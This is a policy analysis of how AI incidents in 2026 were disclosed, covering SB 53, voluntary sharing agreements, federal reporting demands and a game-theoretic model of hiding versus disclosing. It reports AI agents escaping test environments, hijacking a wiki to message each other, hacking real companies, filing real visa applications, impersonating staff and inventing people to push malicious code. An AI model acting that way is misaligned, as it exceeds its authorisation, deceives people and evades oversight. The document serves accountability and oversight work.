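In November, a group led by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to carrying out laws such as SB 53. The guide defends the basic approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. It describes SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws, and says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The gap is large, since SB 53 did not require a report on the best-known AI incident of its first year.

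Since working on the guide, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. An adviser to the project is now at OpenAI. People who move between these organisations can explain each side's concerns to the other, an ability Collins and colleagues call interactional expertise. These moves also give readers reason to examine closely whose concerns shape the rules.

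On 30 November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. Arnold and Llerena want legislators to give agencies limited power to refine the definitions, because events that are surprising today may be routine in a few years. New York's new office can make rules, and its annual reports must include any changes to the law that it recommends. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it doesn't have to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

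## Who disclosed the other incidents of 2026, and when

In six other episodes in 2026, AI agents acted on outside websites or computers without permission. No law clearly set a deadline for reporting most of them, so whoever was running the agents largely decided whom to tell, when, and what to call the event.

| Episode | When it happened | When those running the agents knew | When the public knew | What prompted disclosure | Label |
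|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's agents on a German wiki** | 24 May to 22 June | Unknown, but weeks before the company spoke | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Outside researchers, then Reuters | Misalignment |
| **Australian Medicare statistics portal** | 18 June | Unknown, but about a month before OpenAI told the government | By 23 September | The prime minister announced it | "Actions we did not intend" |
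| **Tests run by the firm Irregular** | Google's in May, one of Anthropic's apparently in June, the rest unknown | Anthropic: apparently 23 July. Meta and Google: unknown | Anthropic: 30 July. Meta: about 6 August. Google: unknown, but by 30 September | Anthropic: no known outsider. Meta: unknown. Google: a newspaper's inquiry | Anthropic: cybersecurity incidents. Meta: "misconfiguration" |
| **Anthropic's visa applications** | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 9 October | Anthropic told the US government | Anthropic: "unintended model actions". White House: "fraudulent use" |
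| **Trajectory Labs' agents on Epoch AI's website** | October | October, exact dates unknown | 13 November | Both organisations published on the same day | Incident |
| **Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute** | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Early August, exact date unknown | The institute itself | Security incident |

### Two episodes that others made public

OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki, wrote about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the takeover lasted two months. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, give the narrower dates in the table. Several of them work at Transluce, a laboratory that looks for traces of AI agents on the public internet.

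Outside researchers found the wiki, which existing monitoring had missed. But according to The Next Web, Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company said anything. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September. Two days later the European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. Outsiders need that date to judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

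In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into a public portal for Medicare statistics, which held totals for health spending and drug subsidies. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta recount. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to report it.

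OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Its wish to wait is understandable, since Hugging Face had guessed wrongly about the attacker in its first statement in July. But that statement was still useful to customers, and Australia could likewise have checked its portal without knowing why the agent had gone there.

The public inbox also contrasts with July, when OpenAI's security staff contacted Hugging Face on the day they found its credentials. The two companies already did business together. A government department that publishes health statistics has no such relationship with an AI laboratory, and may have nobody assigned to read messages from one.

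### One faulty test and several developers

AI companies hire Irregular to test how well their models can hack. One of its exercises asked a model to help a malicious employee break into an invented company. The invented name accidentally matched a real internet domain, and the test environment had internet access. A few models attacked the real company. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot among the hacking the models were supposed to do.

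Anthropic was the first to disclose, announcing on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Meta disclosed one intrusion about a week later. OpenAI also acknowledged that Irregular had reported incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to CyberScoop. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Fischer and Presta write that Google had by then kept quiet for nearly two months.

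It is still unclear when Anthropic and Irregular first had reason to suspect a problem. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether anyone at either company noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and complained that Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter didn't answer this. The office also referred to a June incident involving one of Anthropic's internal research models.

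It is also unclear how many incidents there were. Irregular says that all the later disclosures refer to the issue its first customer announced, and "are not materially separate incidents". One repair fixed the issue for everyone, so the CVE list would count it once, as it would a software flaw. A victim would count break-ins, of which Anthropic, Google and Meta reported seven between them. These could have affected anywhere from three to seven different organisations, because several models attacked the same domain. A database that files each company's announcement separately would list several incidents for what Irregular considers one mistake, but merging them would hide how many companies had to clean up afterwards.

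### Organisations that reported themselves

In the visa case, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model filed 20 incomplete applications over the summer, and the department processed none of them.

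Anthropic discovered the visa incident in late September, told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups cases into four kinds of behaviour, which Anthropic considers much less severe than the intrusions it disclosed in July. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Most of the details about the visas come from a State Department official quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

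In July, another of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and in early October told the police, who complained about the delay of roughly two months. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The same is true of the first visa application, which went unnoticed for more than four months. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, such as California's 15-day limit, does not shorten the time before discovery.

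The AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests AI models for the British government, made the quickest disclosure. It noticed strange data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, nearly all by one Anthropic model. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing the report.

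In October the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that weren't there, and some posed as Epoch's staff. Trajectory moved them to a copy of the site, but they got back to the real one twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events and reports that the agents reached no private data. Trajectory published its own account on the same day. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) reports that Trajectory admitted, among other things, to a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

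Among the six episodes, this pair of reports comes closest to a record that two parties can check against each other. The tester can describe its instructions to the agents, and the website's owner can describe what arrived. Epoch also proposed that such tests require, at minimum, the target owner's consent, active monitoring during the test, and a full report afterwards.

### What the label changes

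According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode, called it misalignment and said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour during training, evaluation or deployment. The company promised its own disclosure framework within weeks.

OpenAI's statement is about half right. ETSI's format for AI incidents and the European Commission's template both existed by then, so a company could have based a report on either. But there was no agreed rule on whether to report when a model misbehaves and no damage follows, and the ISO standard won't supply one.

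The gap matters because different descriptions of an event lead to different rules. The American entries in this table draw on Merken and Scarcella (2026), *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, and the European entries draw on The Next Web.

| How a company describes the event | Rules that may follow |
|---|---|
| **A cybersecurity breach** | EU code of practice: report within five days. US-listed companies: disclose within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. US state laws: notify people if certain personal data leaked |
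| **Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment** | EU code of practice: report within 15 days |
| **Misalignment or an unintended action, with no damage** | No obvious deadline in the EU, and no general duty under US federal law |

The label a company gives an incident has no legal force of its own. If a regulator finds that an agent stole personal data, it won't matter that the company filed the case under research. But the company chooses the label first, and that choice tends to determine which staff handle the incident and which deadlines they look up. If the label carries no duty to report, a regulator may never learn of the incident and so never be able to dispute the label.

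By calling the incident a "misconfiguration", Meta places the fault with the people who set up the test rather than with the model. Irregular's account partly supports this, because the test environment had internet access by mistake. Irregular also argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, since most advanced models found the real company easy to break into. But in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, and their instructions gave them internal addresses for the target. A developer would want to know why models went elsewhere in the few remaining runs, but would have no reason to ask if the incident were described only as a "misconfiguration".

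Anthropic, a State Department official and the White House described the visa case differently within two days. Anthropic wrote of unintended actions, the official stressed that nobody had hacked the department's systems, and the White House accused the company of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of them. Fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, which is hard to attribute to a model that filled in the wrong copy of a form. The official's description seems the most accurate about the computer systems, but it omits that a government office received 20 applications for people who had not applied.

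The six episodes don't show that any company picked a label to avoid reporting. OpenAI called the wiki episode misalignment and still filed a report with the EU, and Meta announced its misconfiguration publicly. "Misalignment" is arguably also the more alarming word, and the more useful one for anyone trying to prevent a repeat. OpenAI had missed what its agents were doing in the server takeover of early July because it treated the takeover as an ordinary security problem. So a company that describes such an event accurately may end up using the label that carries the fewest legal duties. The rules would have this fault even if every company were honest.

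The rule for listed companies has a similar weakness. It protects investors, and an intrusion that badly disrupts a small firm may not matter to the shareholders of Google or Meta. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, according to a caption in Hoefer's article, so it may soon come under the same rule.

### Whether outside evidence brings disclosure

Neely argues that Trajectory and Epoch published because each was certain the other would. No regulator had asked either to publish. If this is true more generally, companies disclose incidents when someone else already has the evidence, and a shared record will mostly contain cases that would have become public anyway.

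Several of the episodes fit this pattern. OpenAI spoke about the wiki after researchers had found it, and Google spoke about Gemini after a newspaper had. In Australia, the victim announced the incident. But Neely's own example is less certain than it looks because, as he concedes, both organisations also had reputations for openness to protect.

Irregular does not fit the theory well. It had the logs and knew which customers' models were involved, yet Google stayed silent for weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Irregular says it withheld its own account until the relevant customers had commented, out of respect for their processes. A contractor that depends on AI companies for its income has little reason to embarrass them. The pressure on a company probably comes from outsiders who are free to publish and likely to do so, such as a prime minister or a newspaper.

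Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications is the best counterexample from a company. The State Department had received all 20, but apparently nobody there knew that an AI model had sent them. Anthropic could have said nothing, at least for a while, but it told the department about two weeks after finding out.

However, late September was an unusually risky time to keep such a secret. Transluce had just published evidence of agents probing an Australian government website, and on 30 September it published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had already admitted that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. Anthropic and five other companies had also just signed an accord on AI safety with the White House. Fear of exposure, the new accord and a sincere policy of openness would each have led Anthropic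 to disclose, so we can't tell from its report which of them mattered.

AISI also disclosed its incident voluntarily, though some of what its agents did was publicly visible on GitHub. The volunteer who refused the malicious code had seen this activity without knowing who was behind it. AISI's disclosure is weak evidence of how companies behave, because AISI sells no models and its job is to find and publicise this kind of behaviour.

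Anthropic's announcement of 30 July is harder to explain by outside pressure, since there is no sign that a journalist or a victim was about to go public. It came nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers quickly found similar incidents after that breach which nobody had discovered or disclosed before. None of the May and June events in the table became public before late July, perhaps partly because few people had looked for such incidents until the breach gave other companies a reason to check their logs.

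The theory therefore explains about half of the disclosures. It better explains how much the public learns. Anthropic's report didn't name the State Department or the Philadelphia police, but readers could identify both within a day or so because they spoke publicly themselves.

### Incidents that stayed hidden

The table includes only incidents that became public, so it is a poor sample for judging how often companies stay silent. Suppose, hypothetically, that outsiders could trace ten incidents in a year and companies disclosed all ten. Suppose companies also disclosed five of another 100 incidents that nobody outside could trace. The public would see 15 incidents, a third of them volunteered without pressure, and might think well of the industry, even though companies had kept the other 95 hidden.

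The public list of incidents appears to be incomplete, though nobody knows the real figures. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over allegedly unsafe testing and claimed that its agents had escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The alleged total depends on what counts as an escape. If the case reaches discovery, the evidence could show how many of these events OpenAI had recognised at the time and what it had called them.

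Transluce's first investigation found signs of agent activity from at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incident then known. The researchers searched public traces of requests that the agents had sent through urlquery.net, a web security service. Outsiders using this method would miss agents that used a private route or stayed inside their developer's network. Some of the activity listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* has no known owner, so there is nobody to ask for the records that outsiders cannot see.

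The known cases also come almost entirely from developers and specialist testers. In *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky hacky*, the security newsletter Risky Bulletin asks whether an ordinary customer would notice its rented model attacking someone else, given that the laboratories took days to notice. The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may never see the incident either. Matias and Zhang conclude that reporting should cover everyone who supplies or uses a model. They also think New York's law gives some of these parties a reason to avoid reporting, and propose making reports cheaper to file.

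### The federal response

The visa applications led the US government to demand, for the first time, that AI companies report incidents. On 4 October, President Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI.) Five days later, after hearing from Anthropic, the force declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional".

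The statement, which Curi and colleagues reprint in full, doesn't define an incident or name a penalty. It presents disclosure as a national security obligation and mentions a memorandum of understanding with the laboratories, but cites no law. As of 16 September, Merken and Scarcella had found no general requirement for companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, although members of Congress had proposed one. The demand is better understood as strong political pressure than as a reporting law, but companies that want government contracts and goodwill may still comply.

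The force also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with both the public and the affected organisations, but these aims can conflict. Anthropic had left out names because the organisations asked it to and because details could help the next intruder. A usable rule would have to let a company tell the victim everything immediately and the public somewhat less until the victim has fixed the weakness, as security researchers already do with software flaws.

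*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force adopted a charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The force has a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), which would fall in mid-February 2027 if counted from that meeting.

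The next day NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. Three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The others cover preparation, monitoring, evidence and recovery. For example, companies should set up a channel for outsiders to report what an agent has done to them.

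The document's most useful contribution is the term *control incident*, for events that had no reporting category. In a control incident, an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The document distinguishes this from a cybersecurity incident: an AI system is the source of the first, while a computer system or information is the target of the second, and one event can be both. It also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

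Because the two categories can overlap, a company no longer has to choose between "security" and "misalignment". The Hugging Face breach would belong in both. The wiki and the visa applications would be control incidents even though nobody lost any data. Calling an event a misconfiguration wouldn't remove it from the category, because the document lists exploiting a misconfiguration among its examples.

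People will argue over the word "uninstructed", however. The agents in Irregular's test were told to attack a company with a certain name, and they attacked a company with that name. Irregular maintains that it never told them to go outside the simulation, but a developer's lawyer could say that they followed instructions. The definition also excludes actions caused by prompt injection, so the invented furniture shop would have had a cybersecurity incident but no control incident, although its customers would notice no difference between the two.

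The practices also advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scores for incident severity, and leave a common approach to future work. Until then, one company may record as a near miss what another records as a minor control incident, and officials will have trouble comparing the reports they receive.

In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Parnes objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices tell developers to coordinate with whoever is affected, but as long as they are voluntary, a victim such as the Australian government can't insist on being told sooner, or on the notice going somewhere better than a public inbox.

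It also matters who receives the reports. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them. The Super Intelligence Force is nearly the opposite, since one of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public about safety. Staff at the NIST centre that helped write the practices might have been more neutral recipients. But they now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

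On 3 December the task force and the heads of AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of their accord, which is still not binding. One goal is for the companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). This would let someone outside each company see the evidence. But if the companies choose and pay the auditors, the auditors may let their clients disclose incidents first, as Irregular did.

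## Why competitors withhold, and the agreements meant to make them share

Four of the companies whose models behaved in unintended ways in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, along with Amazon and Microsoft. Its director, Meserole (2026), describes it as an industry-supported non-profit that brings leading developers together to work on safety and security. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of their most capable models.

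### What the Forum's members share

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats to the models, such as who is trying to gain unauthorised access and how
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

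Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive the information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which they may use it, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. All nine concern safety or security, so a company may not use a rival's warning to make its product more attractive in other ways, though the rival would find it hard to prove that the company had done so.

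The public knows little about how much the members share. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but it gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or only one does. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a member, systematically shares incident data with other companies.

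The most specific example of sharing comes from the blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. It reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese "distillation", the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Rivals can share such information fairly easily, because a warning about a common outside attacker doesn't embarrass the company that sends it.

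There is no public evidence that the Forum played any part in the incidents of 2026. In its July statement on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI described its contacts with the victim, the owners of other affected services, the maker of the flawed software and several outside advisers, but did not mention the Forum. Members may still have exchanged confidential warnings.

The agreement is a poor fit for such incidents anyway. Hugging Face, the Australian government and the Philadelphia police are not members, so a members-only channel could not have warned them. If an agent broke into another company during a test, a member would probably have to report it as a capability of concern, since the incident is neither an outsider exploiting a flaw nor an attack on a model.

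Irregular's faulty test was a better opportunity, because it involved models from four of the Forum's members. The first company to notice could have warned the other three, which could then have checked their logs. If any company did send a warning, it didn't lead all four to disclose promptly to the public, and the published terms don't require members to tell the public what they learn.

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum separates information sharing from incident reporting. It describes a report as a one-way notice to an authority, usually compulsory, after an event that meets a definition. Sharing is continuous and mutual, and the Forum warns that its value "erodes quickly" if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. It therefore recommends that taking part in sharing not trigger a duty to report, and that most near misses go through voluntary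 channels.

GovAI, by contrast, wants near-miss reports to be compulsory. The Forum could cite the success of NASA's voluntary reporting system for pilots, though NASA publishes what it learns and compulsory investigations cover accidents. The Forum's members would learn about near misses from each other, while everyone else would depend on what the members chose to release.

### Who pays for a report and who benefits

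An AI developer that reports an incident may lose customers, face lawsuits and show competitors where its product is weak. The legal risk may be limited. Fischer and Presta think companies mostly bear no legal responsibility when agents break out, and the US law against computer break-ins requires proof of intentional access. But California sued OpenAI in November anyway, so these limits will reassure few company lawyers.

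Most of the benefit of sharing an incident report goes to others, because the developer that writes it has already had the incident. If one developer explains how its agents escaped from a test, five others can close the same gap without paying for an investigation.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models why companies withhold security information from each other. In their model, a company on its own spends on security until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of losses. If companies share what they learn, each can get the same protection for less money, so each spends less. Security may still improve, depending on how much the shared information helps, and all the companies can be better off. But each company would do better still by using the others' information and withholding its own. Without a reward for sharing or a penalty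 for withholding, the companies stop sharing and spend too little on security.

Competition can give firms more reason to share. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing firms whose customers care about security. In the model, sharing makes both firms' products more attractive, so the firms have less need to cut prices to win customers. The gain is larger when the products are close substitutes, because price competition is then fiercest. Larger firms also gain more. A firm that shares more has reason to spend more on security, and vice versa.

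This sounds promising for AI, where many customers can switch between similar models, but whether it applies depends on how customers react to bad news. If an escaped agent makes people distrust AI agents in general, every developer gains from helping the others prevent the next escape, roughly as airlines do after a crash. If customers instead move from the company that had the incident to one that didn't, rivals gain and the company has a strong reason to keep quiet. Both reactions are plausible, and which one occurs could depend on the type of information. A jailbreak that works on every model is a shared problem, whereas an account of one company's careless supervision mostly hurts that company.

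### Why silence doesn't give a company away

In theory, customers could assume the worst of any company that says nothing, which would push most companies to disclose. Suppose an inspector has graded every restaurant in a town, and owners can choose whether to display their grades in the window. The restaurants with the top grade display it. Diners then assume that an empty window means a lower grade, so owners with the second-best grade display theirs too, and so on until only the worst restaurants have empty windows. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out versions of this argument in separate papers in 1981.

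The argument fails if the inspector has visited only some of the restaurants. Diners then can't tell whether an empty window means a bad grade or no grade. Ronald Dye made this point about company managers in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If investors don't know whether a manager has news, a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

AI developers are like the restaurants that may or may not have been inspected. Outsiders know that developers run many tests, but not whether an agent escaped from one of them. An airline can't hide a crash this way, because people would notice the missing aircraft.

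### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the chance of exposure matters. Suppose a firm is worth 100 if it has had no incident, 60 if it has disclosed one, and 30 if it is caught hiding one. Outsiders know that 30% of firms have had an incident, but not which ones.

If there is no chance of exposure and every affected firm hides its incident, all firms look the same. Outsiders value each of them at the average:

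0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88

An affected firm gets 88 by keeping quiet and 60 by disclosing, so it keeps quiet. As a result, each firm without an incident loses 12, because it is worth 100 but can't prove it.

Now suppose that an affected firm that hides has a chance *p* of exposure. If all affected firms hide, those that escape exposure still mix with the firms that had no incident. A silent firm is then worth:

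*V* = (70 + 18 × (1 − *p*)) ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − *p*))

A firm that hides gets 30 if someone exposes it and *V* if nobody does, for an average of 30*p* + (1 − *p*)*V*. With a 50% chance of exposure, *V* is about 92.9 and a firm that hides gets about 61.5 on average. This is more than the 60 it would get by disclosing, so firms still hide. Setting the average payoff from hiding equal to 60 gives 9*p*² − 58*p* + 28 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.53. If the chance of exposure is higher than that, a firm does better to disclose even if all the other affected firms hide.

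Hiding an incident is more tempting when all other affected firms disclose, because outsiders then assume that a silent firm has had no incident and value it at 100. A single firm that hides can expect 30*p* + 100 × (1 − *p*), or 100 − 70*p*, where *p* is the chance of exposure. This is less than the 60 it would get by disclosing only when *p* is above 4/7, or about 0.57, so keeping every firm disclosing takes a slightly higher chance of exposure.

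Between 0.53 and 0.57, some affected firms hide and others disclose. At 0.55, for example, about 47% of them hide.

Outsiders' suspicions also matter. If outsiders came to believe that 60% of firms had had an incident, universal hiding would break down at about 0.42 instead of 0.53. ABC News recounts that several other AI companies came forward with incidents of their own after the Hugging Face breach. The breach gave them a reason to search their logs, and it may also have raised outsiders' suspicions, which would help explain the disclosures.

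This model simplifies how companies decide. Some managers disclose because they think it is right, and a company that expects further incidents may want a reputation for honesty. The chance of exposure also varies. It is high when an agent breaks into a company with a good security team and close to zero when the agent never leaves its developer's network. The model therefore predicts that shared records will contain many incidents with outside victims and few purely internal ones, even if internal ones are more common.

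### What would change the choice

The same numbers give a rough idea of what different remedies could do. The table shows how high the chance of exposure must be before every affected firm discloses.

| Change | Value in the example | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | Disclosed incident: 60; caught hiding: 30 | 57% |
| **A better form makes reporting cheaper** | Disclosed incident: 61 | 56% |
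| **A larger penalty for hiding** | Caught hiding: 10 | 44% |
| **Legal protection for firms that report** | Disclosed incident: 75 | 36% |

The sizes of these changes are also invented, but a gain of 1 from a better form is probably an overestimate. Even if an AI incident report took a hundred times as long as a carmaker's two-hour crash report, the staff costs would be trivial compared with the loss of a large customer. A shorter form won't persuade a company to report if it expects to lose a third of its value by doing so. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record, which is surely right once the facts are in the record.

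A fine of any size deters a developer only if there is a chance of getting caught. California's fines are so small that they would have little effect on a large developer even if it were caught.

Audits and outside detection directly raise the chance that an incident is exposed. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers and disclosures by developers, victims and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Firms with no incidents should welcome audits, since in the example each would gain up to 12 by proving it had none.

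Employees can also expose an incident. If 100 people know about it and each independently has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 63%. That is enough to make disclosure the better choice in the example. If only ten people know, the chance is below 10%. In practice, colleagues influence each other, so the chances aren't independent. Still, protecting employees who speak up should have the most effect on incidents that many people know about. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that its car had dragged a woman, but the authorities still had to learn it from another agency.

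The experts in *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, ranked sharing information and incident reports second for importance but only sixth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and could profit from the recommendations.

### Companies that don't look

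A company can withhold only the incidents it knows about, and finding them can take a lot of work. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, it noticed that its search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. The company used its Claude model to review those and found the same four incidents.

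This is good evidence that an outside examination can help even when a company is willing to disclose. Preparing the transcripts revealed the gap, so METR didn't have to catch Anthropic hiding anything.

Rules that punish companies for hiding incidents can fail when companies don't look for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that Europe's reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. A company that never searches its transcripts can truthfully say it has nothing to report. Heavier penalties might discourage searching, because they make it riskier to know about an incident and not report it.

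One answer is to require companies to look for incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents, and give customers and other outsiders a clear way to report them. They must also keep the records for at least five years. These measures would help a company learn of incidents that outsiders have noticed, but it would still need to search its own transcripts to find the rest.

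The Next Web also reports that OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. OpenAI could adopt this duty on its own, but a company that discloses alone looks worse than its silent rivals, and a law that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage. Such a law would also be easier on large companies that can afford to search for these incidents than on small ones that can't.

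### Can a standard form reveal what is missing?

A defender of standard records could object that a common form does more than save time, because when every developer is asked the same questions, readers will notice if one leaves a question blank. In Dye's terms, the form would reduce outsiders' doubt about whether a company has something to report.

Required fields make it harder to omit facts from reports that somebody has filed. A required field for what the car did after the collision would have forced Cruise either to mention the dragging or to lie about it, and lying carries more risk than leaving something out. But if a developer never mentions an internal incident and nobody knows to expect a report, there is no blank field to notice.

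Some of these missing reports would become visible if victims also filed reports and all reports of one event shared an identifier. Hugging Face could have opened a record on 16 July with the developer's name left blank. Other companies could then have checked their logs against it, and a developer that stayed silent would have risked being matched to the record later. This would not help with incidents that have no outside victim.

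Regular reports would make it harder for companies to hide incidents. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. If a company publishes on a fixed schedule, people notice a missing report. If it must also state that it found no other incidents, it can no longer hide one just by keeping quiet. However, OpenAI still decides what to include, and The Next Web reports that researchers have found at least ten websites that OpenAI's agents used but the company had not disclosed.

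So a standard form can raise the chance of exposure somewhat, provided it comes with common identifiers and regular filing. Whether this changes anyone's behaviour depends on the starting chance. In the worked example, raising it from 20% to 30% would have no effect, while raising it from 50% to 60% would move everyone from hiding to disclosing.

### Sharing centres, pooled data and antitrust law

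Competitors in other industries already share information about cyberattacks. Since the late 1990s the US government has encouraged industries such as banking and electricity to set up *information sharing and analysis centres*. A bank that finds malicious software on its network can send the details to its industry's centre, which passes them on to other banks, usually without naming the source.

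Few centres publish how many of their members contribute, so there is little evidence on how well they overcome free riding. Figures exist for Automated Indicator Sharing, a government system for exchanging technical signs of attacks, such as the addresses of malicious servers. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one major contributor stopped sharing. A count of indicators is a crude measure, since one good warning can be more useful than many outdated addresses, but the fall suggests that a voluntary system can depend on very few contributors.

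A centre can discourage free riding by restricting its best information to members who contribute. This works for attack data because every large bank comes under attack, so a bank that never sends anything looks suspicious or lazy. But an AI developer that never reports an escaped agent may not have had one. Requiring contributions would also tempt members to send trivial cases and withhold embarrassing ones.

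Pooling anonymous data, as airlines do, avoids some of the embarrassment. Each developer could tell a trusted third party how often its agents tried to leave their test environments, and get back the group's average. In a group of six, a company could work out the average of the other five but not any single rival's figure, though in a group of two it could work out the other's figure exactly. With so few frontier developers, pooled rates are safer to share than anonymised descriptions of incidents. The rates would be comparable only if all the companies counted attempts in the same way and looked equally hard for them.

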